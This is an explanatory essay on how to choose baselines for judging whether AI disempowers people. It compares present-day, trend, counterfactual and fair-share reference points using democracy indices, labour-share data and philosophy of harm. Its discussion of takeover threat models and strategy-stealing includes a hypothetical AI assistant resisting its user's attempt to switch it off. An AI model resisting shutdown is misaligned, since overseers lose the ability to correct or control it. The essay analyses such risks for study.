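# Baselines for judging human disempowerment by AI

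## What a claim of disempowerment compares

Human disempowerment by artificial intelligence (AI) means that people become less able to affect the outcomes they care about, whether through money, work, votes, culture or force. Researchers who study the large-scale risks of AI describe several ways this could happen. AI systems might seize power outright, or a small group might use them to seize power from everyone else. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower route, in which companies, governments and ordinary users hand one task after another to AI until human decisions have little effect.

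To say that AI has disempowered people is to say that they have less power than some reference level, called the baseline. Two people can agree on every fact about an economy run by AI and still disagree about whether it has disempowered anyone, because they are using different baselines.

### The form of the claim

A group G is disempowered at time t, relative to a baseline B, when

I(G, t) < B(G, t)

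where I(G, t) is the influence the group actually has and B(G, t) is the influence it has according to the baseline. The size of the loss is B(G, t) − I(G, t).

The baseline B can change over time, so a group can be disempowered even while its influence grows, if the baseline grows faster. A positive result from the subtraction means that the group falls short of B, but it does not identify the cause, which could be AI, a war or a bad harvest. Only some baselines, such as a world without AI, include the cause in the comparison.

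*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a mathematical model of a person who takes advice from an AI system, is one of the few works on the subject to state its claim as a subtraction. Its disempowerment index is the value that the person, as they were at the outset, could have attained with no adviser, minus the expected value of what they go on to do with the adviser, judged by the goals they held at the start. A benevolent adviser lowers the index. The paper lists a limitation of this baseline. People who rely on an adviser lose their unassisted skill through disuse, but the index always compares them with their original, unassisted selves, so after ten years the baseline assumes skill they no longer have.

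### Four things to fix

A claim that AI disempowers people compares their influence with a baseline. The comparison is meaningful only if we specify whose influence we mean, what they have influence over, whether we are measuring the level of their influence or their share of the total, and what the baseline is.

Whether a change counts as a loss can depend on the choice of G. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response to the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, grants that human wages may disappear but argues that people would still own the capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income would go to human owners, and the human share of income would not change, though a small minority would hold most of it. If G is humanity, it loses no income share, but if G is everyone who lives by working, it loses almost all of its share. The essay calls this outcome a concentration of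 power among humans, not the disempowerment of all of them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) has the same difficulty with its score for effective human agency, which runs from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong agency). The paper notes that the score does not specify how influence is distributed among people, and that choosing which forms of influence matter is a normative judgement.

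The second choice is what the influence is over, and literatures that share the word "disempowerment" differ on this. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude for what they call situational disempowerment potential. In their sense, a person is disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. A deceived millionaire can therefore be more disempowered than a prisoner who sees the situation clearly and acts on their own values. They found severe potential for disempowerment in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Sharma and colleagues say that their concept concerns outcomes and not capacities, so this rate is not evidence either way about how much capacity people have to steer an economy or a state.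 They do suggest a link between the two, because teams of humans and AI assistants might outcompete unaided people while producing work that drifts from human values.

A group's level of influence is how much it can bring about, and its share is its part of all the influence there is. When the total grows, a group's level can rise while its share falls. Suppose that people control all 100 units of resources that exist today, and that a generation later they control 150 units out of 1,000, with AI systems controlling the rest. Their level has risen by half, but their share has fallen from 100 per cent to 15 per cent.

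The same level of holdings can count as a gain or a loss, depending on the baseline. If people end up with 150 units, they have gained 50 compared with the 100 they hold today. But if their holdings had been on course to reach 200 by then, they have lost 50 compared with that path.

Writers usually name the group, often "humanity", and a domain such as the economy or the state. They most often leave the baseline unstated, because verbs like "lose" and "erode" sound complete without one. Such omissions have begun to draw criticism in print. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) object that even writers who discuss loss of control at length do not first establish what control is and what people are losing. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) similarly argues that, even within military AI, researchers still need a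 formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment.

### Gradual disempowerment and its reference points

Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that economies, cultures and states currently serve human preferences fairly well, though far from perfectly. People keep them that way explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because these systems cannot run without them. An economy needs workers, who then have wages to spend. A state needs taxpayers and soldiers, and even a totalitarian state needs people who can refuse orders to staff its security forces.

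AI threatens the implicit mechanism first. Once machines do the work better and more cheaply, firms and governments that still rely on people for it fall behind those that do not. The explicit mechanism then weakens too, because a strike by workers nobody needs puts little pressure on anyone. Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states as an existing example of governments growing more independent of their citizens, since these states live on oil revenue or similar income. They add that societal systems already reward some outcomes that are bad for people, and that AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans have.

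The last part of the argument is that these systems interact, so a loss in one domain spreads to others. Money buys political influence, for example, which can then be used to make more money. Attempts to help can also backfire. If the state taxes AI profits and distributes the proceeds, citizens come to depend on a government that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that, even if no AI system seeks power, humans could end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way, perhaps permanently, and that this could end in extinction.

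Much of the dispute over this argument is about I, the influence people would actually have. For example, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* holds that the most convincing versions of the argument depend either on AI systems having the wrong goals or on power becoming concentrated among a few people. B, the baseline, has received less attention, and the original paper uses several different baselines.

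One baseline is historical. Kulveit and colleagues cite a labour share of US output that has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century to show that the economy has long rested on human work. Another baseline is the present. They consider a future in which the economy booms while most activity serves AI operations, and they allow that quality of life, which is different from influence, might not fall "below current levels". In the same sentence they say that this future would still be an enormous loss of human potential, because humanity could no longer direct resources to ends of its own choosing. The baseline for that loss is a future in which people have the wealth that AI creates and also decide what to do with it, a position nobody has ever held.

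Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge part of the difficulty in their section on measurement, where they write that for many societal systems "we lack external reference points" for judging how well those systems serve people. They add that the implicit mechanism is hard even to notice because no one has seen a society without it.

Mixing baselines matters little at the extreme end of the scenario, where people cannot obtain food or shelter, because they have lost influence by almost any standard. It matters a great deal in the middle, when people are comfortable but their role is shrinking, because anyone monitoring the process would have to reach a verdict at that stage.

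Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment, which is close to the distinction between share and level but does not match it exactly. In relative disempowerment, people keep substantial wealth and purchasing power, through owning capital or receiving redistributed income, while their part in economic decisions dwindles. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. The paper's cultural example of relative disempowerment is the Indigenous peoples of North America, many of whom now have better tools for their art and stronger ties between tribes than before, but whose cultures are marginal within modern states. Relative disempowerment is a fall in share, while absolute disempowerment, in the economic case, is a level below some minimum. A population whose level of influence had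 halved but remained comfortable would therefore count as relatively disempowered, and so would one whose level had doubled, as long as both had lost share.

The indicators that Kulveit and colleagues propose have a related gap: they can show a loss only when compared with a baseline. They include the AI share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI, and the proportion of widely consumed content that humans create, each measured at a given date. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* makes a similar objection, that many proposed measures fail to separate empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. If everyone uses AI to write all their code, they may have given something up, or they may just be getting more done. The essay suggests adding other evidence, such as interviews with the people involved.

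### The influence humanity would otherwise have

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) uses philosophers' long-standing distinctions between kinds of power to separate three effects an AI takeover might have on people.

Domination is being subject to illegitimate power. One party has power over another to the extent that it can get the other to do what they would not otherwise do. Such power disempowers people when it is illegitimate, but not when, for example, a basketball coach directs players with their consent and for their good. Incapacitation is the loss of power to do things, above all to build a flourishing life with food, shelter and social ties. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss, as a species, of its say over the direction of civilisation.

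Bales shows that a gain in power for AI does not automatically mean a loss for people. Domination requires someone to dominate, but one person can gain the power to do things without others losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer grows rich, and the patients gain too. AI systems could therefore become very powerful without lowering anyone's level of power, although any increase in their share would reduce someone else's, because shares add up to 100 per cent. Talking about shares, however, requires a common unit for money, votes and force. Bales avoids the phrase "zero-sum" partly because gains and losses of power may have no common measure.

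Bales introduces disenfranchisement as the possibility that humanity will lose "whatever influence we would otherwise have" over the decisions that shape civilisation. The baseline is therefore the influence humanity would have if things went differently, not the influence it has today. The definition doesn't specify how things would go differently, but since the paper is about takeover, the natural reading is a world in which no takeover happens. That world could still be full of AI systems working for people. A world with no advanced AI is a different baseline, and probably a worse one.

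A few lines later, Bales says humanity is disenfranchised "to the extent that humans lack influence over civilisation's shape". This version drops the word "otherwise", which can change the result. If an unrelated disaster would have stripped humanity of its influence by the same date, a takeover removes almost no influence under the first version, but humanity still counts as disenfranchised under the second.

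One of Bales's scenarios is a hard case for every choice of baseline. Humanity keeps most of Earth's resources and runs a flourishing society, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there. People have roughly as much influence as before, but their share of the total is tiny. Whether they have less than they would otherwise have had depends on whether humans would ever have settled the galaxy themselves. Bales counts them as largely disenfranchised but acknowledges that some would deny that this is disempowerment. He leaves the question somewhat open because it is hard to separate from whether the outcome is bad.

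### The control people have now

The present seems the safest baseline because it is real, but using it requires knowing how much influence humanity has now. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025) defines permanent disempowerment as humanity's loss of the ability to exert any meaningful influence over the state and direction of civilisation, which most naturally means an ability humanity has today. In a separate discussion of gradual disempowerment on the online forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that "disempowerment implies loss of control we currently have", and that this control is poorly defined and left implicit.

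The commenter then tried to define it. In the extreme version, whatever humanity unanimously chooses will happen. In a weaker version, a majority of a country's citizens can get what it wants, such as having a particular company switch off a data centre and stop running an AI model. A majority in a liberal democracy cannot reliably do that, because of legal protections and procedures. The commenter doubted that a supermajority could do it reliably, and was sure that it could not do it quickly. The commenter added that a critic could fairly answer that companies already ignore laws and that power is already concentrated, for reasons that have little to do with AI.

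Another participant disagreed, arguing that a supermajority that cared enough could get a law through the US Congress. Where large majorities fail, this participant said, the cause is that power is unevenly spread among humans, which does not make humans as a whole disempowered. The two sides disagree partly about facts, but they also apply the claim to different groups. G has changed from most citizens to all of humanity, so both sides can be right about their own group.

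Some critics go further and argue that people never had control and so cannot lose it, a view Chin and colleagues cite. In the notation above, that sets a present-day baseline at zero, from which no loss is possible. The LessWrong comment supports a weaker claim. A majority that gets its way only some of the time still has something to lose, but nobody can say how much it has lost until someone has measured how often it gets its way now.

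Some definitions avoid the comparison by setting a threshold, a fixed minimum of influence. For those that keep it, there are four main candidates for B:

- The status quo baseline is the influence people have at a chosen present date.
- The trend baseline is the influence they would have if a past trend continued.
- The no-AI baseline is the influence they would have at the same date in a world without AI, or without some specified part of it.
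- The fair-share baseline is the influence they are owed, whatever they have had or would have had.

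## Present-day influence as the baseline

To build a status quo baseline, an assessor chooses a date, t₀, to count as the present, chooses a proxy for influence, and decides whether to record a group's level or its share. In the notation already introduced, B(G, t) = I(G, t₀). The assessor measures again later and subtracts the baseline. Because people actually held this influence, the assessor doesn't have to guess how another world would have turned out, but t₀ and the proxy are hard to choose.

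The choice of baseline date matters a great deal because AI chatbots have spread so fast. In 2019 almost nobody used a general-purpose chatbot, and OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until the end of November 2022. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of people who regularly use such chatbots in the billions. Suppose a freelance translator earned 100 units in 2019, 90 in 2022, and 60 in both 2026 and 2030. By 2030 the translator has lost 40 per cent of their income compared with 2019, a third compared with 2022, and nothing compared with 2026.

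A later baseline can also show a loss that an earlier one would not. Koh, a parent in Singapore, told Beacock and colleagues that AI had made it possible to test whether the clinicians treating a son with autism were worth their expertise. If the chatbot's maker withdrew it in 2030, Koh would have less influence than in 2026 but no less than in 2019. A 2026 baseline therefore includes any influence that AI has already given people and excludes any that it has already taken away.

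### Frozen and rolling dates

If the baseline date is frozen at 2019, an assessor compares influence in both 2030 and 2050 with influence in 2019. A rolling date moves forward with each assessment, so the baseline is B(G, t) = I(G, t − k), where k is the length of the comparison window. With k = 1, the assessor compares each year's influence with the previous year's.

Suppose people's influence falls by 3 per cent a year for 20 years, and a monitoring body sounds an alarm whenever it finds a fall of 5 per cent or more.

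| Year | Influence left | Fall since the previous year | Fall since year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 94% | 3% | 6% |
| 10 | 74% | 3% | 26% |
| 20 | 54% | 3% | 46% |

If people lose 3 per cent of their influence each year, after 20 years they have 0.97²⁰, or about 54 per cent, of what they started with. An alarm that compares each year with a fixed starting date goes off in year 2, but one that compares each year with the year before never goes off.

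A longer window can detect slower declines, but not all of them. A k-year window with an alarm threshold of a misses a steady annual decline of d whenever 1 − (1 − d)ᵏ < a. A ten-year window easily detects a decline of 3 per cent a year but misses one of half a per cent a year, which adds up to 4.9 per cent over a decade and 39 per cent over a century. With rolling dates, a sudden fall also drops out of the comparison once the window has moved past it. If people lost half their influence in one year and never regained it, they would count as disempowered under a one-year comparison only in that year.

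Frozen dates have a different problem because indicators change meaning over time. Union membership might be a good measure of workers' influence in one decade and a poor one in another, so a comparison across 50 years can end up measuring that change instead of a change in influence. A monitoring body could reasonably use both dates, the frozen one to measure the accumulated loss of influence and the rolling one to measure how fast it is being lost now.

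People's sense of what is normal tends to shift as conditions change. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly named this "shifting baseline syndrome". Each generation of fisheries scientists treated fish stocks at the start of its career as normal and measured losses from there, so it overlooked the much longer decline.

There is now a fair amount of evidence for the effect. Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, reviewed 73 studies of how people of different ages perceive the environment. Older people held the higher baseline in 55 of the 64 measures that pointed clearly one way. In one Italian study, the youngest fishers named over 80 per cent fewer depleted seabed species than the oldest did. The review counts the direction of each result, not its size, and Soga and Gaston suspect that fisheries researchers who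 found no age effect may not have published. Many of the studies also asked people how much change they had noticed, and older people have had more years to notice it.

None of these studies covered jobs or votes, so applying the idea to influence is an analogy, though a plausible one. Someone who starts work in 2035 in an office where AI drafts every decision will not remember people drafting them. But with wage statistics and election results, a later generation can look up the earlier level of influence, if somebody kept measuring the right thing.

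### Measuring the present

The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg produces the nearest thing to a global record of political influence, by asking thousands of experts to score countries on their elections, freedoms and checks on government. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 74 per cent of the world's population, about 6 billion people, lived in autocracies at the end of 2025, up from 50 per cent in 2005. Autocracies here include countries that hold elections but fall short of democratic standards, as well as closed autocracies, where 28 per cent of people live. Only 7 per cent lived in liberal democracies, where courts and legislatures also constrain the government.

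Whether people have lost influence, and how much, depends on the baseline year. The share of people living in autocracies has risen by 24 percentage points since 2005, but by only 2 points since the previous year's V-Dem report, which put it at 72 per cent, according to a summary by Democracy Without Borders. Compared with 1975, there has been a large gain, from 36 democracies to 87 today.

The date also depends on the type of average. Nord and colleagues find that democracy has returned to its 1978 level if countries are weighted by population, but only to its 1995 level if they are weighted equally. The population-weighted average suits a claim about humanity because it describes the level of democracy a typical person has.

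Counting the people who have democratic rights produces sudden jumps when a large country is reclassified. Our World in Data, using the same classification, reports that the number fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025. India, with 1.4 billion people, accounts for most of that fall. A baseline fixed just after India's reclassification would leave out most of the loss, although Indians' lives hardly changed so abruptly. Some countries are so close to the threshold that Nord and colleagues put the number of democracies in 2025 anywhere between 74 and 95. Their best estimate has fallen by eight since 2016, which is less than the 21-country gap between those figures.

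The report also uses a rolling comparison, which counts a country as declining on an aspect of democracy if its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least 0.05 lower than ten years earlier and the two confidence intervals do not overlap. By this test, freedom of expression declined in 44 countries between 2015 and 2025 and improved in 11. A country that lost 0.04 every decade would never count as declining, even after falling from 0.70 to 0.50 over 50 years.

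Even a baseline fixed at a past date can shift slightly. V-Dem recalculates its whole dataset every year and corrects past scores, so the figure for 2019 may differ from one release to the next. An assessor should take both readings from the same release. The 72 and 74 per cent in the one-year comparison come from different releases.

Expert scores describe a country's institutions, not how much say people think they have. The newest cross-national figures on perceived say are in the OECD's *Political voice, barriers to participation and implications for trust in government* (2026). The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, surveyed 33 of its members in 2025. On average, 31 per cent of people were confident that their political system lets people like them have a say in what the government does, and 52 per cent were not. Switzerland was the only country where more than half were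 confident. Yet 68 per cent thought that voting has a moderate or significant influence on government. The choice of question therefore determines whether the same population looks mostly powerless or mostly influential.

The 31 per cent is about one point higher than in 2023, so a rolling comparison shows a tiny gain over the same years in which V-Dem finds a decline. This is partly because the two sources cover different countries. V-Dem attributes the recent drop in Western Europe and North America mainly to the United States, which is not on the OECD (2026) list of participating countries. The OECD survey also gives every country equal weight. And it records perceptions, so people who have grown used to having less say may report the same confidence as before.

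Neither source isolates the effect of AI, and much of the decline since 2005 happened before anyone had a capable chatbot.

### Counting the use of AI

Tracking how much people use AI doesn't show whether they have gained or lost influence. Use was close to zero in 2019, so any measure of adoption will show a steep change since then in either case. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* raises this objection against many proposed metrics. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a person who can no longer navigate by the stars but has a satellite navigation device. In their view, this person has lost a skill but has not lost power as a result, which supports the objection.

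In Sharma and colleagues' data on conversations with Claude, the potential for disempowerment, as they define it, was substantially higher in conversations about personal matters, such as relationships and lifestyle, than in technical ones. Counting all conversations alike would hide this difference. Asking users whether they are satisfied does not fix this, because users gave the conversations flagged as potentially disempowering a thumbs-up more often than average.

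Beacock and colleagues interviewed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore in 2025, and most often heard that AI had made people more capable. Rhonda, an American business owner, said it had taken her from fulfilling 60 per cent of her potential to over 80 per cent. This is a status quo comparison on a scale she chose herself. The same people rarely felt more powerful in relation to society. Elsa, a German actor and writer, described "a feeling of powerlessness" about where AI was heading. The researchers recruited people who had already built AI into their daily lives, and they warn that feeling more capable may not translate into material effects. The interviews suggest that a person's influence can rise over their own tasks while it stays flat or falls over institutions, which a count of users would not show.

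More direct tests are possible. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests checking whether human overseers merely rubber-stamp an AI system's decisions by sending them cases they ought to flag. A reply to the essay points out that this will mostly catch failures that are easy to stage, and will miss overseers who spot a problem but have institutional reasons not to act on it, such as fear of liability. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests whether AI assistants support a person's capacity to shape their own future. This gives evidence about the tools, but an assistant could score well while its users lost their jobs to other software.

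### Keeping today's share

A status quo baseline can also serve as a target. The best-known argument in AI safety that people could meet it is in Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name comes from a game theory proof that the second player cannot have a winning strategy in symmetric games such as noughts and crosses, where an extra move never hurts. If the second player had one, the first player could make any opening move and then follow the same strategy, so both players would win, which is impossible.

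Christiano applies a similar idea to the competition for influence over the long-run future. Suppose that humans control 99 per cent of all resources and AI systems with their own goals control 1 per cent. Whatever plan those systems use to gain influence, people with equally capable AI working for them could use an equivalent one. If we divide humanity into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI systems and as good at gaining influence, then by symmetry each group should end up with as much influence as the AI systems. Humans together should therefore keep 99 per cent.

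The baseline is humanity's present share of what Christiano calls flexible influence, which people can use for whatever they later decide on. They therefore don't need to know today what they will want in a thousand years. To keep their share, however, their resources must grow as fast as everyone else's, and small differences in growth rate matter. If AI systems started with 1 per cent of resources and grew them by 10 per cent a year, while the human 99 per cent grew by 5 per cent, the two would be equal after about 99 years. Human resources would by then have grown more than a hundredfold, but the human share would have fallen from 99 per cent to 50.

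Most objections are reasons to expect such a difference. AI systems that care only about the distant future may save and invest more than people, who also want to live well now. Christiano accepted that this could give the AI systems a one-time advantage, but did not think it changed the basic dynamics. A critic replied that even a one-time advantage could mean losing much of the future's potential value.

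Another objection is that people cannot copy a plan they cannot understand. If an AI assistant goes along with its user's mistakes, it will lose influence to a system that has no user to defer to. Christiano answered that the assistant should serve what its user would want on reflection, including the wish to stay in control, and could gather flexible influence for the user without the user following every step. This would let the assistant match a system with no user, but it relies on the assistant to judge what its user would want on reflection. If the assistant judges wrongly, it might resist the user's attempt to switch it off, and the user would then nominally hold a large share of influence that they could not direct.

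People might also give resources away. For example, they might entrust them to an AI system whose goals differ from theirs, because doing so seemed like a good idea at the time.

The argument also doesn't address who holds the human 99 per cent. Its symmetry covers resources that owners can reinvest, such as money and land, but workers cannot reinvest wages they no longer earn. So even where the assumption holds, it protects only the position of people who already own such resources.

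### Worse off than before

Philosophers have argued for decades about what to compare a person's situation with when judging whether they have been harmed. *A Hybrid Account of Harm* (Unruh, 2022) describes the temporal account as the view that a person suffers harm if and only if they are worse off than they were before. The better-known counterfactual account compares them with how they would have fared if some event had not happened. Replacing "worse off" with "less influential" turns the temporal account into the status quo baseline.

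Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, defends a weaker version, on which getting worse off over time is necessary for harm but not sufficient. His main argument starts from a 1927 American court case in which two separate fires joined and burned down a house that either would have destroyed alone. The owner would have been no better off if only one of the fires had occurred. Yet the owner plainly suffered harm, and comparing the owner's situation before and after the fires explains why.

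The argument also applies well to influence. Suppose a city buys an AI system from one firm to replace its elected planning committee. If that firm had not sold it, a rival would have sold the city an equivalent system the same week, so the committee would have been replaced anyway. It would still be strange to say that the committee's members lost nothing, because they used to decide what the city built and now they do not.

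A second argument is that the counterfactual account confuses harm with a failure to benefit. Unruh borrows a case in which Batman plans to give Robin golf clubs, but tries them out and decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off if Batman had not tried them, but Robin has suffered no harm. Unruh adds that losses, unlike missed benefits, generally give people a claim to compensation. By the same reasoning, a company that decides not to give its customers a vote on how it trains its AI has taken no influence away from them.

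The standard counterexamples rest on the intuition that someone can be harmed without becoming worse off than before. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a woman who is wrongfully detained and so misses the Miss America pageant and the million dollars she would have won. She is no poorer than before, but Feinberg held that the detention harmed her. Perry replies that she lost something she already had, the option of entering. He is less sure what to say if the organiser had cancelled the pageant for everyone.

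Similarly, suppose a territory's residents are due to gain the vote in 2030, but the government drops the plan because AI has made it less dependent on them. They had no vote before and have none now. If the reform was already law, Perry's reply works, because they have lost a legal entitlement. If it was merely likely, the case looks more like the cancelled pageant, and the status quo baseline gives a weak answer or none. The baseline has the same problem with the loss that worries Kulveit and colleagues, the loss of a future in which people direct the wealth AI creates, since nobody has ever had that influence.

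The temporal account also has difficulty with declines that would have happened anyway. In Unruh's example, a doctor gives a dying patient a drug that slightly slows the deterioration. The patient is worse off afterwards than before, so the account seems to imply that the doctor did harm. Unruh answers by distinguishing the state of being harmed from the act of harming. The patient is in a harmed state, but it does not follow that the doctor caused it.

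Suppose that a trade union with 100,000 members would shrink to 50,000 by 2035 without AI, but uses AI to organise and shrinks only to 60,000. The union has less influence than before, as the status quo baseline correctly indicates, but it would be a mistake to conclude that AI disempowered it. *What it means for an event to harm* (Zhou, 2024) defines an event as harming a person if and only if it *causes* them to be worse off than before. A claim that AI disempowered someone needs the same causal condition.

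The baseline date also matters when AI prolongs an existing loss of influence. In Unruh's version of a related case, a patient is about to recover when a doctor gives them a drug that delays the recovery. The patient is no worse off than the day before, but is worse off than before falling ill, and the drug prolongs that harm. Now suppose that a country lost its democracy in 2015, and that its rulers use AI surveillance to prevent a return to free elections in 2030. A rolling comparison with 2029 shows no change, while a comparison with a frozen date before 2015 shows a loss that has gone on for longer.

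### Today's distribution as the norm

Unruh thinks the temporal account cannot handle one counterexample. A patient born with a painful condition has never been better off, so comparing their present with their past cannot show that the condition harms them. Unruh therefore adds a second test, under which a person is harmed if they are badly off, regardless of how well off they were before.

About 2.3 billion people live in closed autocracies, and many of them have never cast a vote that could remove a government. Under a status quo baseline set in 2026, their political influence starts close to zero, and only a further fall counts as disempowerment. If influence is measured in shares, any gain for them is also a loss for someone else, so a dictator who has to give up power to voters counts as disempowered.

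A present-day baseline treats today's distribution of influence as the norm without any argument that it is a good one. If the baseline were fixed in 2005, the norm would be a world with half its people in autocracies, and if it is fixed in 2026, the norm is a world with three-quarters. Designers of AI agents face a similar problem when they penalise an agent for changing its starting state, since people may want that state changed. If a government used AI to keep its subjects voteless for another century, later generations would have as much say as people there have now, so the baseline would show no loss.

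## A continued historical trend as the baseline

A status quo baseline counts every fall in influence as a loss, even a fall that began long before anyone used AI. A trend baseline makes allowance for such falls. The assessor chooses a past period, or window, fits a line to the influence a group had during it, and extends the line to the date of the assessment. Only the gap between the line and what actually happened counts as a loss or a gain. With a straight line, the baseline is

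B(G, t) = I(G, t₀) + s(t − t₀)

where t₀ is the last year of the window and s is the average change per year within it.

Suppose workers receive 60 per cent of national income, and their share has been falling by 0.2 percentage points a year. After 20 years the trend baseline is 60 − (0.2 × 20) = 56 per cent. If AI leaves the share at 57 per cent, workers have lost 3 percentage points against the status quo baseline but gained 1 against the trend baseline.

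The trend baseline can also be the stricter of the two, because people can gain influence and still have less than they would have had if the trend had continued. This is the best argument for using a trend. People take out mortgages and train for careers expecting things to continue roughly as they have, and a trend baseline can capture the loss of an expected improvement.

A falling share cannot follow a straight line forever, since a share of 60 per cent that falls by 0.2 points a year reaches zero after 300 years. An assessor could instead assume that the share falls by a constant percentage each year. The two baselines barely differ after 20 years, but after a century the straight line gives 40 per cent and the constant percentage gives 43 per cent.

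### Is the labour share stable?

The labour share is the percentage of economic output that goes to workers as pay and benefits. It is a crude proxy for economic influence, partly because it combines a chief executive's pay with a cleaner's, but few other indicators have such a long record.

Kulveit and colleagues follow an old view in economics when they treat the US share as stable over more than a century. In 1939, John Maynard Keynes called this stability one of the best-established facts in economic statistics, and Nicholas Kaldor later included it in a well-known list of regularities. If the share has no trend, s is zero and the trend baseline is the same as the status quo baseline.

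Many economists now think the labor share has been falling since about 1980, but others put the start later. According to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), the Federal Reserve official Michael Barr said in a November 2026 speech that the share stayed between 60 and 65 per cent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. In an article on its methods, the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the US figure, describes a slow decline of about 2 points between 1947 and the turn of the century, then a faster one.

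The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives the newest official figure for the labour share, 53.0 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. In the first quarter of 2000 it was 63.9 per cent, according to the newsletter Popular Information. These figures cover businesses outside farming, about three-quarters of the economy. A broader measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of all US income, was 49.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). If that holds, 2026 will be the first year below half since 1929.

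Workers' pay has risen even as the labour share has fallen. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, the labour share fell by 1.6 per cent (about 0.9 percentage points), according to the *Nonfarm Business Sector* series in FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database. Hourly pay rose by 1.0 per cent after inflation over the same year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

The worldwide decline is smaller. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, estimated in September 2024 that workers' share of global income had fallen by 1.6 percentage points since 2004. According to Gulf News' *Workers see dramatic fall in share of global income*, the ILO estimated that workers earned $2.4 trillion less in 2024 than they would have if their share had stayed at its 2004 level. This comparison uses a status quo baseline fixed at 2004. If the share was already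 falling before then, a trend baseline would give a smaller shortfall.

Economists have proposed several causes for the decline in labour's share. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman studied more than 50 countries and attributed about half of the decline to cheaper investment goods, especially computers, which led firms to use more capital and less labour. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin pointed to offshoring, because US firms now import many of the labour-intensive parts of what they make. Robert Lawrence argued that technology had made each worker so much more productive that labour became, in effect, more plentiful relative to capital, which lowered labour's share. GDN Online, a news site, adds weaker trade unions and, possibly, AI. These explanations could all be partly true, but they differ in why the trend would continue. The effect of offshoring, for instance, may end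 once there are no more jobs to move.

Some of the decline may be an artefact of measurement. Self-employed people's income mixes pay for their work with a return on their capital, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics separates the two by assuming that they earn the same per hour as employees. Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin attributed about a third of the decline to this assumption. The assumption cannot explain the whole decline, because the broader series leaves out the self-employed and still fell from 57.7 per cent in 1980 to 51.9 per cent in 2024.

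A second dispute is about depreciation, the part of output that only replaces worn-out equipment. The official labor share includes it in output. *Labor’s Share of Income Little Changed Since 1948*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative US think tank, subtracts it and finds that workers consistently received about two-thirds of what remained, apart from a brief rise around the late-1990s technology boom. Subtracting depreciation seems reasonable for a claim about influence, since nobody can spend that money on anything else. On this measure the trend before the most recent falls was close to flat, so under a trend baseline very little of any later decline would count as expected.

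### Choosing the window

FRED's *Shares of gross domestic income* gives the broader series for every year from 1929 to 2024, so different windows can be tested on real data. Suppose an assessor in 2014, when employees' share was 52.2 per cent, wanted a baseline for 2024. For each of three windows, the table draws a straight line from the first year's share to the last year's and extends it by ten years. The actual share in 2024 was 51.9 per cent.

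| Window | Change per year (points) | Baseline for 2024 | Actual share compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1929–2014 | +0.03 | 52.5% | 0.6 points below |
| 1970–2014 | −0.14 | 50.8% | 1.1 points above |
| 2000–2014 | −0.31 | 49.1% | 2.8 points above |

Measured against the trend from the longest window, workers have lost influence. Measured against the trend from either of the others, they have gained it, although the labour share fell slightly over the decade. The results differ because 1929 was a low point and 1970 was the peak. The end of the window matters too. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that the labour share usually drops by about 1.3 points in the three quarters after a recession ends and then levels off, so the trend from a short window that ends soon after a recession is likely to be too steep. Fitting a line to every year in the window, not just the first and last,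 reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

The choice of series matters as much as the window. Between 1987 and 2024, employees' share of all income fell by 4.7 points. FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, which covers private businesses and includes the self-employed, shows a fall of 9.5 points over the same years. If the baseline used the second series, a fall about twice as large would count as a continuation of the trend.

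Windows that end in 2019, before AI chatbots spread, give much more consistent results. The 49.6 per cent recorded in the third quarter of 2026 is more than 2 points below the extended trend line whichever starting year the assessor picks, and about 2.5 points below it with a window of 2000 to 2019. So the recent fall is a real departure from the earlier trend, at least on this measure.

AI did not necessarily cause this shortfall. About 1.1 points of it had appeared in 2022, too early for ChatGPT to have had much effect, and the pandemic had disrupted labour markets by then. Human Resources Online's *Global labour income share continues to decline* reports the ILO's finding that nearly 40 per cent of the global fall in labour's share of income since 2004 happened between 2020 and 2022.

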